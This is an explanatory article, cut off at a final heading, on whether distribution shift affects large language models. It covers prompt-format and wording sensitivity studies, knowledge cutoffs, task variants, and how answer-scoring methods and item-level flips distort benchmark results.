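# Prompt sensitivity, outdated knowledge and changed tasks: did distribution shift carry over to large language models?

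## What did the 2021 warning say, and what would it mean for a language model?

Engineers build a machine learning system by adjusting a model until it does well on a collection of examples, then use it on new inputs. This works well as long as the new inputs resemble the examples. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from so much text that it is not obvious whether distribution shift is still a concern for them, or what it would look like if it were.

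Suppose a supermarket puts cameras on its self-service tills so that shoppers need not look up the code for loose fruit. The supplier trained the model on photographs from one bright shop in summer. In December, in another town, the pears are a different variety, they come in paper bags and the light is yellow, so the till charges for potatoes. This change in conditions is a natural distribution shift, an unintended change that comes from new places, users or times. A shopper who deliberately uses a small printed sticker to make an avocado register as an onion is mounting an attack, which needs different defences because the attacker will look for a new trick once the old one fails.

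Researchers differ on which shifts count as natural. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and counted a shift as natural only if the test images were unmodified photographs. They called any shift made by altering existing pictures "synthetic", whether the change was simulated fog or an attacker's edits to the pixels. They had good reason to separate the two, because models that did well on altered images often did no better than others on new, unaltered ones.

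### The robustness section of the 2021 agenda

The warning comes from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which four researchers from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI released in September 2021 and revised in June 2022. This research agenda names four areas that they thought needed work, with robustness first, followed by monitoring, alignment and the safety of the institutions around AI. The robustness section treats accidents and attacks separately, and only the part on accidents is relevant to natural shifts.

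That part argues from rare and extreme events. It opens with the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, set off a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value. A more everyday example is the stop sign. A sign may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and sometimes a driver should ignore it, for instance when a traffic officer holds it upside down or when it's printed on someone's shirt. Each situation is rare, but there are a great many of them, and a mistake in any one can kill. Statisticians call such a collection of rare cases a long tail.

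Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that more data would solve this problem. They wrote, "Leveraging existing massive datasets is not enough to ensure robustness", and pointed to driving models that had learned from internet data and petabytes of road recordings but still failed on unusual roads. They also did not consider human performance a sufficient standard, since the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 had caught whole groups of people unprepared.

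They therefore advised researchers to spend less effort testing "mild" shifts, which lower accuracy a little, and more testing "wild" ones, which lower it a lot. They wanted tests with novel and extreme conditions, including some that people find hard, and simulated environments in which a random shock permanently changes what comes after. They also wanted work on errors that a model carries out competently, such as when a digital assistant that can buy a plane ticket with a credit card buys one to the wrong city. Because no training set can cover every situation, models would also have to adapt to a changing world and improve from new experience.

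The section doesn't mention prompts (the text that a user gives a language model) or training cutoffs (the dates at which models' training data end). Prompts appear later in the agenda, in a passage on hidden capabilities. Users of one image generator had found that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request markedly improved the picture. The example illustrated that developers may not know what their models can do, rather than that models are unreliable. Applying the robustness warning to prompt wording or out-of-date knowledge is therefore an interpretation, and whether it fits well is debatable.

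### Robustness as something other than accuracy

A model may do better on shifted data simply because it is a better model overall. Taori and colleagues use two imaginary classifiers to show why this makes robustness hard to compare. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, while the other scores 90% and 76%. The second does one point better on the shifted test, but its score drops by 14 points between the two tests, compared with 5 for the first.

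Their answer is to ask what score one should have expected. They took 78 ordinary image classifiers, with no special measures for robustness, and plotted each as a point: accuracy on the standard test along the horizontal axis, accuracy on the shifted test up the vertical. After a rescaling that stretches out the values near 0% and 100% (each accuracy *a* becomes the logarithm of *a*/(1 − *a*)), the points lie close to a straight line. On one of their shifts, a careful re-creation of the standard ImageNet test with new photographs, the fit was almost perfect. The line supplies a function β, which takes a model's standard accuracy and returns the shifted accuracy that is usual for models of that quality. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that:

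ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on familiar data and acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted data. Suppose models that score 80% on familiar data usually score 60% on shifted data. Then β(0.80) = 0.60, and a model that scores 80% on familiar data and 66% on shifted data has 6 points of effective robustness, even though its accuracy drops by 14 points. Effective robustness is relative to the usual drop, so a model with that drop scores zero, however large the drop is.

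Effective robustness can also mislead if read alone, because a training method may raise it while making the model worse on both the original and the shifted test. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes. On a test made of neighbouring video frames, classifiers hardened against attacks showed 6.7 points of effective robustness on average, yet for one common network design the hardening lowered accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points.

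For a drop in score to count as a failure of robustness, the shifted test must also be no harder than the original. People classify the photographs in the original and re-created ImageNet tests about equally well, which is direct evidence that the new test is not harder. Without such a check, a lower score could reflect either a brittle model or a harder test.

By this standard, the doubt about massive datasets seems reasonable but unproven. In the image study, only training on larger and more diverse data helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5 points of effective robustness on the dataset shifts, while another, trained on 300 million images collected by Google, had slightly negative effective robustness. Quantity alone was not enough, and nobody could predict which data would help.

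Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied the method to language in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. The familiar data was SQuAD, a large set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles, and the shifted data were 15 other sets, with questions about texts including Amazon reviews, New York Times stories and medical articles. They fitted the baseline to models given full additional training on SQuAD. Models given no such training, which answered from just the passage and the question, did much better on the shifted data than the baseline predicted from their SQuAD scores.

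The meaning of that height is less clear. For a model with extra training on SQuAD, questions about Wikipedia resemble the data from that training, and questions about product reviews don't. For a model without that extra training, this distinction doesn't apply. Its original training text may well have contained plenty of both, in proportions that nobody outside the developer knows. The formula still returns a number, but the number no longer compares performance on the kind of data the model was trained on with performance on a different kind.

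### What lies outside a language model's training data

The trouble comes from how developers train these models, which they do in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) from the ones before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning as by-products. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on instructions, good responses and people's preferences between responses, until it behaves as an assistant. This second stage is instruction training, which developers usually count as part of "post-training".

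Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026, describes this sequence. The model was pretrained on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic text written by other models, and was then post-trained. Anthropic gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026.

A model's knowledge tapers off gradually near its cutoff. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and lists the training data cutoff separately. The page gives a reliable cutoff of May 2026 for Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model reports that some of the data dates from as late as July. Training data includes some text from the last weeks before a cutoff, but not much, partly because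 people keep writing about a month's events for years afterwards. It therefore helps to distinguish the reported cutoff, which the developer announces, from the effective cutoff, the point at which a model's knowledge thins out in tests.

The same summary shows why it is hard to establish that something is "outside the training data." Opus 5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens from web crawls, software code, mathematics, licensed collections, scanned or otherwise acquired printed texts, conversations that users had agreed to share, and the output of other models. Because the summary lists only categories, an outsider who writes a test question cannot check whether the training data included the question, a paraphrase of it or its answer.

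Researchers get around this in different ways. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a corpus of simple machine-written stories that is small enough to inspect and should contain no typing errors, then introduces typos into a chosen share of the words. Typos are therefore new to a model trained from scratch on the clean stories, which no one can say of a commercial model. A more common approach is to pick a reference prompt and call departures from it out-of-distribution. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), one task is to identify the book a passage comes from. The reference passages run from 10 to 64 words, and a passage of 128 words, or the same request in a reworded template, counts as out-of-distribution. This is a sensible experimental choice, but it measures distance from the experimenters' own prompts, and the model's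 training data may have held thousands of passages of either length.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that broad pretraining covers more of the world, so fewer inputs are unfamiliar, but it also becomes easier to mistake familiarity for robustness. A test may resemble the pretraining data, and the model could still fail if the goal, the prompt style or a hidden assumption changed. The text also counts the scoring rule as part of the distribution.

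### Three candidate forms

If we can't search the training data, we can still ask what changes between ordinary use and the case that causes trouble. The inputs *x* and correct outputs *y* that a model encounters follow a joint distribution, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x). A shift can change the inputs, P(x), or the right answer to a given input, P(y | x). The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls the second kind concept drift and gives the example of a word that used to signal a negative opinion but becomes slang for something good.

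Some failures might come from the layout of a prompt. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt of the form `Passage: <text> || Answer:`. A person would hardly notice if dashes replaced the colons, and the correct answer would be the same. Only *x* changes, and only in its prompt format, meaning the separators, capitals, spacing and option labels as distinct from what the prompt asks. The paper considers only formats that a user with no hostile intent might plausibly choose. The variants are synthetic by the image researchers' strict rule, because a program generates them, but they stand in for a difference that arises naturally when two people type the same request.

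**An event after the cutoff.** On June 12, 2026, three days after it first released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suspended access to the model to comply with US export controls. It restored access on July 1. The correct answer to "Can customers use Claude Fable 5?" was therefore yes on June 10, no on June 15 and yes again on July 2. P(y | x) changed, since the same question had different correct answers on different dates. A model whose training data end before June has no information about these events from that data, and Anthropic warns in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that answers about events after a cutoff may be inaccurate. In this case, Anthropic added the information to Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's first message. Willison (2026) quotes the notice, which describes the suspension because it happened after the training data ended.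 Developers cannot write such a notice for every event, but a model with a search tool can look some of them up.

Task variants are altered versions of a known problem, with new numbers, added clauses or changed rules. For example, in a well-known puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one of them. Left alone together, the wolf eats the goat and the goat eats the cabbage. The solution, which is all over the web, begins by taking the goat. If the wolf instead ignores goats and eats cabbages, taking the goat first leaves the wolf alone with the cabbage, so the farmer has to start with the cabbage. Nothing about the world has changed, and the puzzle's text still determines the answer. Task variants are a candidate for distribution shift because a rare input closely resembles a very common one but needs a different answer.

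## How much can the layout and wording of a prompt change a model's score?

In language models released between 2019 and 2023, including GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, prompt changes that most readers would consider trivial moved accuracy by several points on a typical task and by more than 70 points on a few. These scores do not describe current models, but the experiments still matter because they supplied the methods, and most of the headline numbers, that people use when they argue about whether language models are brittle.

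### The order of the examples

The problem became visible with GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. GPT-3 was pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, so users gave it tasks through few-shot prompts, which show a few solved examples before the question. To classify film reviews, for instance, a user would write out several reviews, each followed by "Sentiment: Positive" or "Sentiment: Negative", then add a new review and end the prompt with "Sentiment:". A scoring program then checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "Positive" or "Negative" as the continuation.

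Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, varied the parts of such prompts one at a time. They drew ten sets of four example reviews and tested each set in all 24 possible orders on a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Reordering the same four examples could raise accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than chance, to 93.4%, close to the best results then known. Even with only two examples, the model scored 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

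Adding examples to the prompt did not reliably improve accuracy. Accuracy still varied widely with 16 examples, and a single example could be worse than none. When sorting short descriptions into 14 topics, the same model averaged 36.0% accuracy with no examples and 25.9% with one.

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested how the order of the examples in a prompt affects accuracy on eleven classification tasks, using six models of 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Larger models were sometimes much less sensitive to order. On film reviews, the standard deviation of accuracy was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 0.6 for the 175-billion-parameter one. But on telling subjective sentences from objective ones, it rose from 2.9 points for the smaller model to 7.3 for the larger. The smaller model varied less on this task because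 it was guessing, averaging 49.1% on a two-way choice, against 71.2% for the larger one. Raw variation is therefore a poor way to compare models of different ability, since a model that cannot do a task will look robust on it.

Orders that worked well for one model also didn't reliably work well for another. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% with the next size down. Across all 24 orders, the rankings for the two sizes of GPT-3 were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

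### FormatSpread

Only few-shot prompts involve choosing an order for examples, but every prompt has a layout. Sclar and colleagues therefore kept the examples and their order fixed and varied only the prompt format, using a tool they called FormatSpread.

The tool splits a task's original format into fields. Each field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text, and another string joins one field to the next. A hand-written grammar lists the permitted separators, joining strings and capitalization, as well as numbering styles (A, 1 or i) and brackets for multiple-choice questions. The words of the labels never change, so all the formats the grammar generates from one original have the same meaning. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instructions change to match. Extra rules exclude unnatural layouts, such as a line break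 inside each field but none between fields. Some odd formats remain, and Sclar and colleagues concede that people are less likely to type, say, a double colon.

The quantity of interest is the spread, the gap between a model's best and worst format on the same task. For formats p₁, …, pₙ and a set of questions D:

spread = maxᵢ acc(pᵢ, D) − minᵢ acc(pᵢ, D)

Computing the spread exactly for one task with 320 formats and 1,000 questions requires 320,000 answers. FormatSpread estimates it with fewer by focusing on the formats that seem likely to be the best or worst. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over that format's true accuracy. In every round, it draws a random value from each distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution with the results. Formats that seem accurate therefore get most of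 the testing, but those with few results are still tested occasionally. FormatSpread uses half of its answers to find the best format and the other half to find the worst, starting from the earlier results. With 51,200 answers per task, this method came within 1 point of the true spread, whereas dividing the answers equally among the formats came within 4.

The table shows four pairs of formats, each pair from a different task. The two formats in a pair differ in only one choice. The mark `\n` is a line break and `<text>` is the slot.

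| Difference | Lower-scoring format | Accuracy | Higher-scoring format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon or space | `passage:<text>\n answer:<text>` | 4.3% | `passage <text>\n answer <text>` | 82.6% |
| Space after the colons | `input:: <text> \n output:: <text>` | 41.8% | `input::<text> \n output::<text>` | 61.6% |
| Capitals | `COMMENT: <text> ANSWER: <text>` | 61.4% | `comment: <text> answer: <text>` | 71.4% |
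| Capitals | `Passage : <text>. Answer : <text>` | 37.2% | `PASSAGE : <text>. ANSWER : <text>` | 44.1% |

The task in the first row is to say which of four kinds of stereotype a passage concerns. Random guessing would score about 25%, so a score of 4.3% means the model was systematically wrong, presumably because it favoured a label that was seldom correct. The result also depends on the scoring rule. These accuracies are based on which permitted answer the model rated most probable. When the model's output instead had to begin with the right answer, the format with colons did better, by 61.2% to 33.2%.

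Such pairs are extreme cases. Sclar and colleagues tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks with ten random formats each and found a median spread of 7.5 points. For LLaMA-2, an open-weight family from Meta, a fifth of the tasks had spreads of at least 15 points in every setting. The 76-point figure usually quoted from the paper is a maximum for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

The spread also grows with the number of formats tried, because each new format can set a new high or low. Going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of tasks. The standard deviation is more informative for someone who picks a single format arbitrarily. For the smallest LLaMA-2, the median standard deviation across 500 formats was about 4 points.

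### Larger models, more examples and instruction training

The effect remained with a large model, with more examples and after instruction training. A search over 320 formats with the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 gave a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. Giving that model five examples instead of one lowered the maximum only to 84.1. Falcon-7B, another open-weight model, still had large spreads after instruction training.

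A 2024 study by Cao and colleagues found a similar result for the chat versions of LLaMA-2, according to Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). Average performance improved from the 7-billion to the 70-billion-parameter model, but the variation between prompts rose slightly, and the largest model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. In Sadrieh's own tests, some answers still depended on wording.

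GPT-3.5 was noticeably less sensitive to format, with a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats, though its maximum was still 56.2. On the stereotype task, where LLaMA-2-70B ranged from 4% to 84%, GPT-3.5 ranged from 80% to 85%. Sclar and colleagues had to score GPT-3.5 by matching its output because OpenAI did not expose the probabilities, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But on the open-weight models, output matching produced larger spreads than scoring by probability, so it probably did not make GPT-3.5 look less sensitive than it was. Even in 2023, then, the largest spreads were found in particular models, not all of them.

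The layout that works better for one model often works worse for another, so the problem can't be solved by having everyone adopt the same layouts. Sclar and colleagues compared pairs of layouts to see whether the one that did better with one model also did better with another. Between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, it did so 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even between Falcon-7B and its own instruction-trained version, the figure was only 61%.

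A researcher who compares two models in only one format may be measuring which model that format happens to suit. When one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, switching to another format gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points in 14% of cases. In about three quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so sampling error is a poor explanation for most of them.

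### Rewording the instruction

People vary their words as well as their punctuation. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks from two benchmarks, then checked the results by hand. LMENTRY consists of very simple language tasks, such as writing a word that lacks a given letter, and BIG-bench Hard collects tasks on which models had scored below the average person. The check left about 240 valid wordings per task in LMENTRY and 175 in BIG-bench Hard.

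The study's 6.5 million test instances come from 16 open-weight models on the 25 paraphrased tasks. A smaller test added four OpenAI models, and another 14 tasks used human-written paraphrases. Summaries of the study often cite 6.5 million instances, 20 models and 39 tasks together, although these numbers do not all come from one experiment.

Tiny edits again had large effects, and in no consistent direction. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction lowered the score of one Flan-T5 model by 28 points on average and raised that of a larger model in the same family by 46. OpenAI's models were also sensitive to small edits. When GPT-3.5 had to say which of two words was longer, putting the words in quotation marks raised its accuracy from 4% to 70%, but in a different phrasing of much the same question, the quotation marks lowered it from 55% to 24%. Mizrahi and colleagues picked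 these examples from a very large number of possible pairs because they were striking. They also scored each wording on a sample of at most 100 questions, so chance could explain gaps of a few points, but not gaps of 60.

Their main interest was in rankings. To measure how far different wordings agree about which models are best, they used Kendall's W. Let *m* wordings each rank *n* models, let Rᵢ be the sum of the ranks that model *i* receives, and let R̄ be the average of those sums. Then:

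W = 12 Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 when every wording ranks the models in the same order, because the rank sums are then as far apart as possible. It falls close to 0 when the orders have nothing in common and the sums are similar. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks, which is weak agreement, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. The BIG-bench Hard prompts included an example of the expected answer format, which may have made the results more stable. On 15 of the 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found two valid wordings that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. In one case, a model came first under one wording and ninth under another.

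A published score from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about which of two models is better, at least for models of that generation. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that developers report an average over many wordings. Someone building one product can instead compare each model's score with its best wording, since the product will use that wording. The two measures can differ widely. On a rhyming task, two models tied for first at 74% with their best wordings but averaged only 17% and 15% over all wordings.

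### Why would layout matter?

The best-supported explanation is that a prompt biases the model towards certain answers regardless of the question. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the examples, labels that came near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in general. When the prompt's examples were three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter version classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative, although half were positive. In the 14-topic task, it answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist", although the two topics were equally common.

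They then measured this bias by putting "N/A" where the review should go. An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but after one pair of examples GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Their correction divides each label's probability by the probability that label received for "N/A". Suppose a real review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". The corrected values are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the answer switches to "Negative". The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and usually reduced the variation in accuracy between sets of examples.

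Lu and colleagues found further support for this explanation. Most of their failing orders produced very lopsided answers. Choosing orders only by how balanced the answers were, without knowing which were correct, improved accuracy by a relative 13%. However, when they applied the "N/A" correction to the largest GPT-2, accuracy rose but still varied widely between orders. Biased labels also can't explain much about LMENTRY's writing tasks, where the model has to produce a word or a sentence rather than choose from a short list of labels.

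Another suggested explanation is token boundaries. The software that cuts text into tokens often attaches a space to the word after it, so deleting one space can change which tokens the model receives. In the second row of the table above, removing the spaces after the double colons raised accuracy by 20 points. This fits the explanation but is only a hint, because the edit changed the text as well as the tokens. Sclar and colleagues did not separate the two effects by giving a model identical text cut up in different ways.

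A simple classifier, given the internal values of the smallest LLaMA-2 just before it answered, could tell which of ten formats the prompt had used, with at least 98% accuracy on all 31 tasks examined. Tasks on which the formats were easier to tell apart also tended to have larger spreads. So information about the layout is still present in the model after it has read the question, but this finding is compatible with any of the explanations.

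The explanation closest to distribution shift is that models do worse with prompts unlike those in their training data. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) tested this for wording in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*. They could not rely on counting how often each prompt appeared in the training data, because only 9 of their 108 prompts for a news-sorting task appeared there word for word, so they used perplexity instead. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p that pretraining reduces. It is low when a model can easily predict each token of a text, which suggests that the model has seen similar text before. On the news task, OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, had 40.9% accuracy with one manually written prompt and 71.2% with another. Across all the task's prompts, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77, so more predictable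 prompts usually did better. The link was moderate for translating single words in nearly every language tested, and almost absent for judging whether sentences were grammatical. On film reviews, less predictable prompts did slightly better.

Other findings on whether familiarity matters are also mixed. Mizrahi and colleagues cite Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), who found that instruction-trained models did better on instructions from their training than on new paraphrases, as one would expect if familiarity mattered. But Mizrahi and colleagues' own results were just as unstable on paraphrases that people wrote after the models' training had ended, none of which could have been in the training data. Familiarity also has trouble explaining the layout results, because models agreed only weakly about which formats were better. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models presumably learned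 from much the same text, so the same formats should have been rare for both, yet they agreed only slightly more often than chance.

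## How much of that change comes from the way answers are scored?

A benchmark score depends on the scoring program as well as the model. A reworded prompt may lead a model to give the same correct answer in a different form. If the program can't parse that form, the score falls even though the answer is still correct. This could explain some of the large swings in older models' scores.

### Two ways to read an answer

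Many tests use one of two scoring methods. In the first, which the GPT-3 experiments used, the model never writes an answer. Instead, the program takes whichever answer label (such as A, B, C or D) is most probable as the next token. This takes little compute and always produces an answer, but it assumes that the model is about to write a label. An assistant trained to reply in sentences may be about to write "The" or "I" instead. The four labels then share a tiny part of the probability, and the most probable label may not match the answer the model would have given in a full sentence.

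The second method is answer extraction. The model writes freely, and the program searches the output for a fixed pattern. *ABCD* (2026) describes the patterns in the standard scoring code for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose options run from A to J. One pattern is "answer is" followed by a letter. If the other patterns fail, the program takes the last standalone letter from A to J in the output.

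Suppose the question is which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, and option A is oxygen and option B is carbon dioxide. A model writes, "B is correct, because plants absorb carbon dioxide. They release the gas in option A." The response doesn't contain the words "answer is", so the program falls back on the last standalone letter, records A and marks the model wrong. If the prompt had told the model to finish with "The answer is" and a letter, it would probably have been marked right. The pronoun "I" is also a standalone letter between A and J, so the program would record "B, I think" as option I.

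Such errors occur in practice. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* lists correct answers that the company's public ranking of models had marked wrong. In one case, a model gave a triangle's perimeter as 14 + 7√2 inches in its final sentence, but the scoring program extracted no answer. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a rule for scoring maths in several languages that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. The rule would turn "2.000", which means two thousand in German, into 2.

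Pattern-based scoring can lower some models' scores substantially and leave others unchanged. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks, with instructions to end with "Final answer:" and the answer. It compared the scores from a pattern-matching program with the verdicts of a large language model, which matched human verdicts 97.5% of the time in a check of 3,212 labels. On multiple-choice tests, the program lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 23.8 points and its ranking by about 18 places, but didn't lower Gemma-3 27B's score. It nearly always found an answer in Qwen's output but then failed to match it to the answer key. On maths, it lowered Llama-3 70B's score by 30.4 points, 29.0 of which came from outputs in which it found no answer.

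Those comparisons used one prompt format, so they show only that bad scoring can distort a ranking of models. Scoring errors can look like prompt sensitivity only if they are more common with some prompts than with others.

### Replacing the pattern with a judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this by scoring the same models under the same prompts in two ways. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. Four were open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left three of the open-weight models out of one benchmark, which asks questions about stories, because its texts were too long for those models. The multiple-choice templates labelled the options with letters or numbers, and some asked for a reply in a set form, such as "I have chosen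 option" followed by the choice.

On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional scoring compared the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options, which was possible only for the open-weight models. The alternative was an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

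On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under probability scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points. An accuracy of 25% is no better than guessing, so under the worst template the option probabilities carried almost no information about the answers Gemma-2 would have written.

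Rankings of the models became steadier too. For each pair of templates, Hua and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σₖ dₖ² / (K(K² − 1))

Here *K* is the number of models and dₖ is the difference between model *k*'s ranks under the two templates. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. With four models, swapping two models with adjacent ranks gives 0.8. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation among the four open-weight models rose from 0.30 with probability scoring to 0.92 with the judge, so most pairs of templates ranked the models in the same or nearly the same order.

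The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the correlation among the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. It was therefore still unclear which of these models was best at hard science, even with good scoring. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the judge made almost no difference, with an average correlation of 0.96 under either method, because the conventional program already simplified expressions and checked whether two of them were mathematically equal. A careful scoring program can evidently score answers well enough without a judge.

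Hua and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, which belongs to the family that produced the most extreme results with FormatSpread. Scoring its answers with the judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. This is good evidence that scoring inflated some of the early estimates. It doesn't show how much scoring inflated FormatSpread's results, because that tool searched hundreds of layouts for the best and worst, mostly on models without instruction training. Those models were also biased towards particular labels, and a judge would rightly mark the resulting answers wrong.

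### Stable averages and changed answers

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely a product of the evaluation method. For average scores on their benchmarks, they make a strong case. But an average can stay the same while many of the answers behind it change, as in this invented example with five questions and three prompts:

| Question | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
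| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | right |
| 3 | right | right | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | right | right |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Accuracy** | **60%** | **60%** | **60%** |

The standard deviation across prompts is zero, yet three of the five questions show item-level flips, where the model answers correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another with the same meaning.

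Flipped answers are especially hard to detect from overall accuracy on large benchmarks. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of a share *f* of a test's *N* questions correctly, independently under each prompt, while its answers to the rest never change. The standard deviation of its accuracy is then ½√(f/N). With 1,000 questions, a fifth of them unstable, this is 0.7 points. A standard deviation of half a point, like Gemma-2's, could therefore occur even with a fair number of unstable answers.

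The human labels in the same paper show that such answers were common. Three students graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model per benchmark. Across the six benchmarks, 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. The figure was 86% for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, 68% for GPT-4.1-mini on MATH and 52% for Gemma-2 on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues present the overall figure as support for their conclusion, but it also means that the verdict changed with the template for about a quarter of the questions.

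Agreement is no longer perfect if even one of the 12 templates gives a different verdict, so 73% doesn't mean that changing the template once would alter a quarter of the verdicts. Some apparent flips may also come from the graders, who agreed with one another less on questions about stories. Grader disagreement is unlikely to explain the GPQA result, because agreement was high there. With only 50 questions, though, the 52% is uncertain by about 14 points either way.

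Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, looked for flips on a larger scale, with 13 models and four benchmarks. They reworded the questions themselves, whereas Hua and colleagues mostly changed the text around them. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks removed those that had changed the meaning. In a sample of about 1,250 pairs, human checkers agreed with the automatic results 92% to 98% of the time. On the factual benchmarks, a panel of four language models graded the answers.

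The table gives the results for GPT-4.1. The "usual verdict" on a question is the most common verdict across all its wordings. The change in accuracy is the difference between the accuracy based on usual verdicts and the accuracy of the answers to the original questions.

| Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Usual verdict differs from original | At least two different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
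| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | +0.1 | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.2 | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | −0.4 | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | −3.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% |

On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly changed because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Some of the changed verdicts are not flips between right and wrong, because the factual benchmarks also allow the verdict "not attempted". A model that gives a wrong answer to one wording and declines to answer another therefore counts as having changed.

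Imperfect paraphrases also explain some of the changes. When Faghih and colleagues required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase of the school maths questions too, the share of questions on which GPT-4.1's usual verdict differed from the original fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. GPT-4.1-mini's share halved to about 1.4%, while the weaker LLaMA-3 8B's fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. Imperfect paraphrases may therefore have caused a good part of the stronger models' small remaining instability on easy maths.

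An earlier study of multiple-choice questions, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), supports the same conclusion. Averaged over the models tested, 15% to 30% of questions received two or more different answers when the wording changed.

It is harder to say whether the wording itself causes these flips. A model that assigns two answers almost equal probability may switch between them after any small change, or even when the same prompt is run again. Hua and colleagues and Faghih and colleagues both used settings meant to give the same output every time, so neither group measured how much more often a new wording changes the verdict than resampling with the original wording would.

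A stable average may be all that matters to someone choosing between two models. But it doesn't help someone who asks a question once and gets a wrong answer when a different phrasing would have produced the right one.

### When an unreadable answer is a real failure

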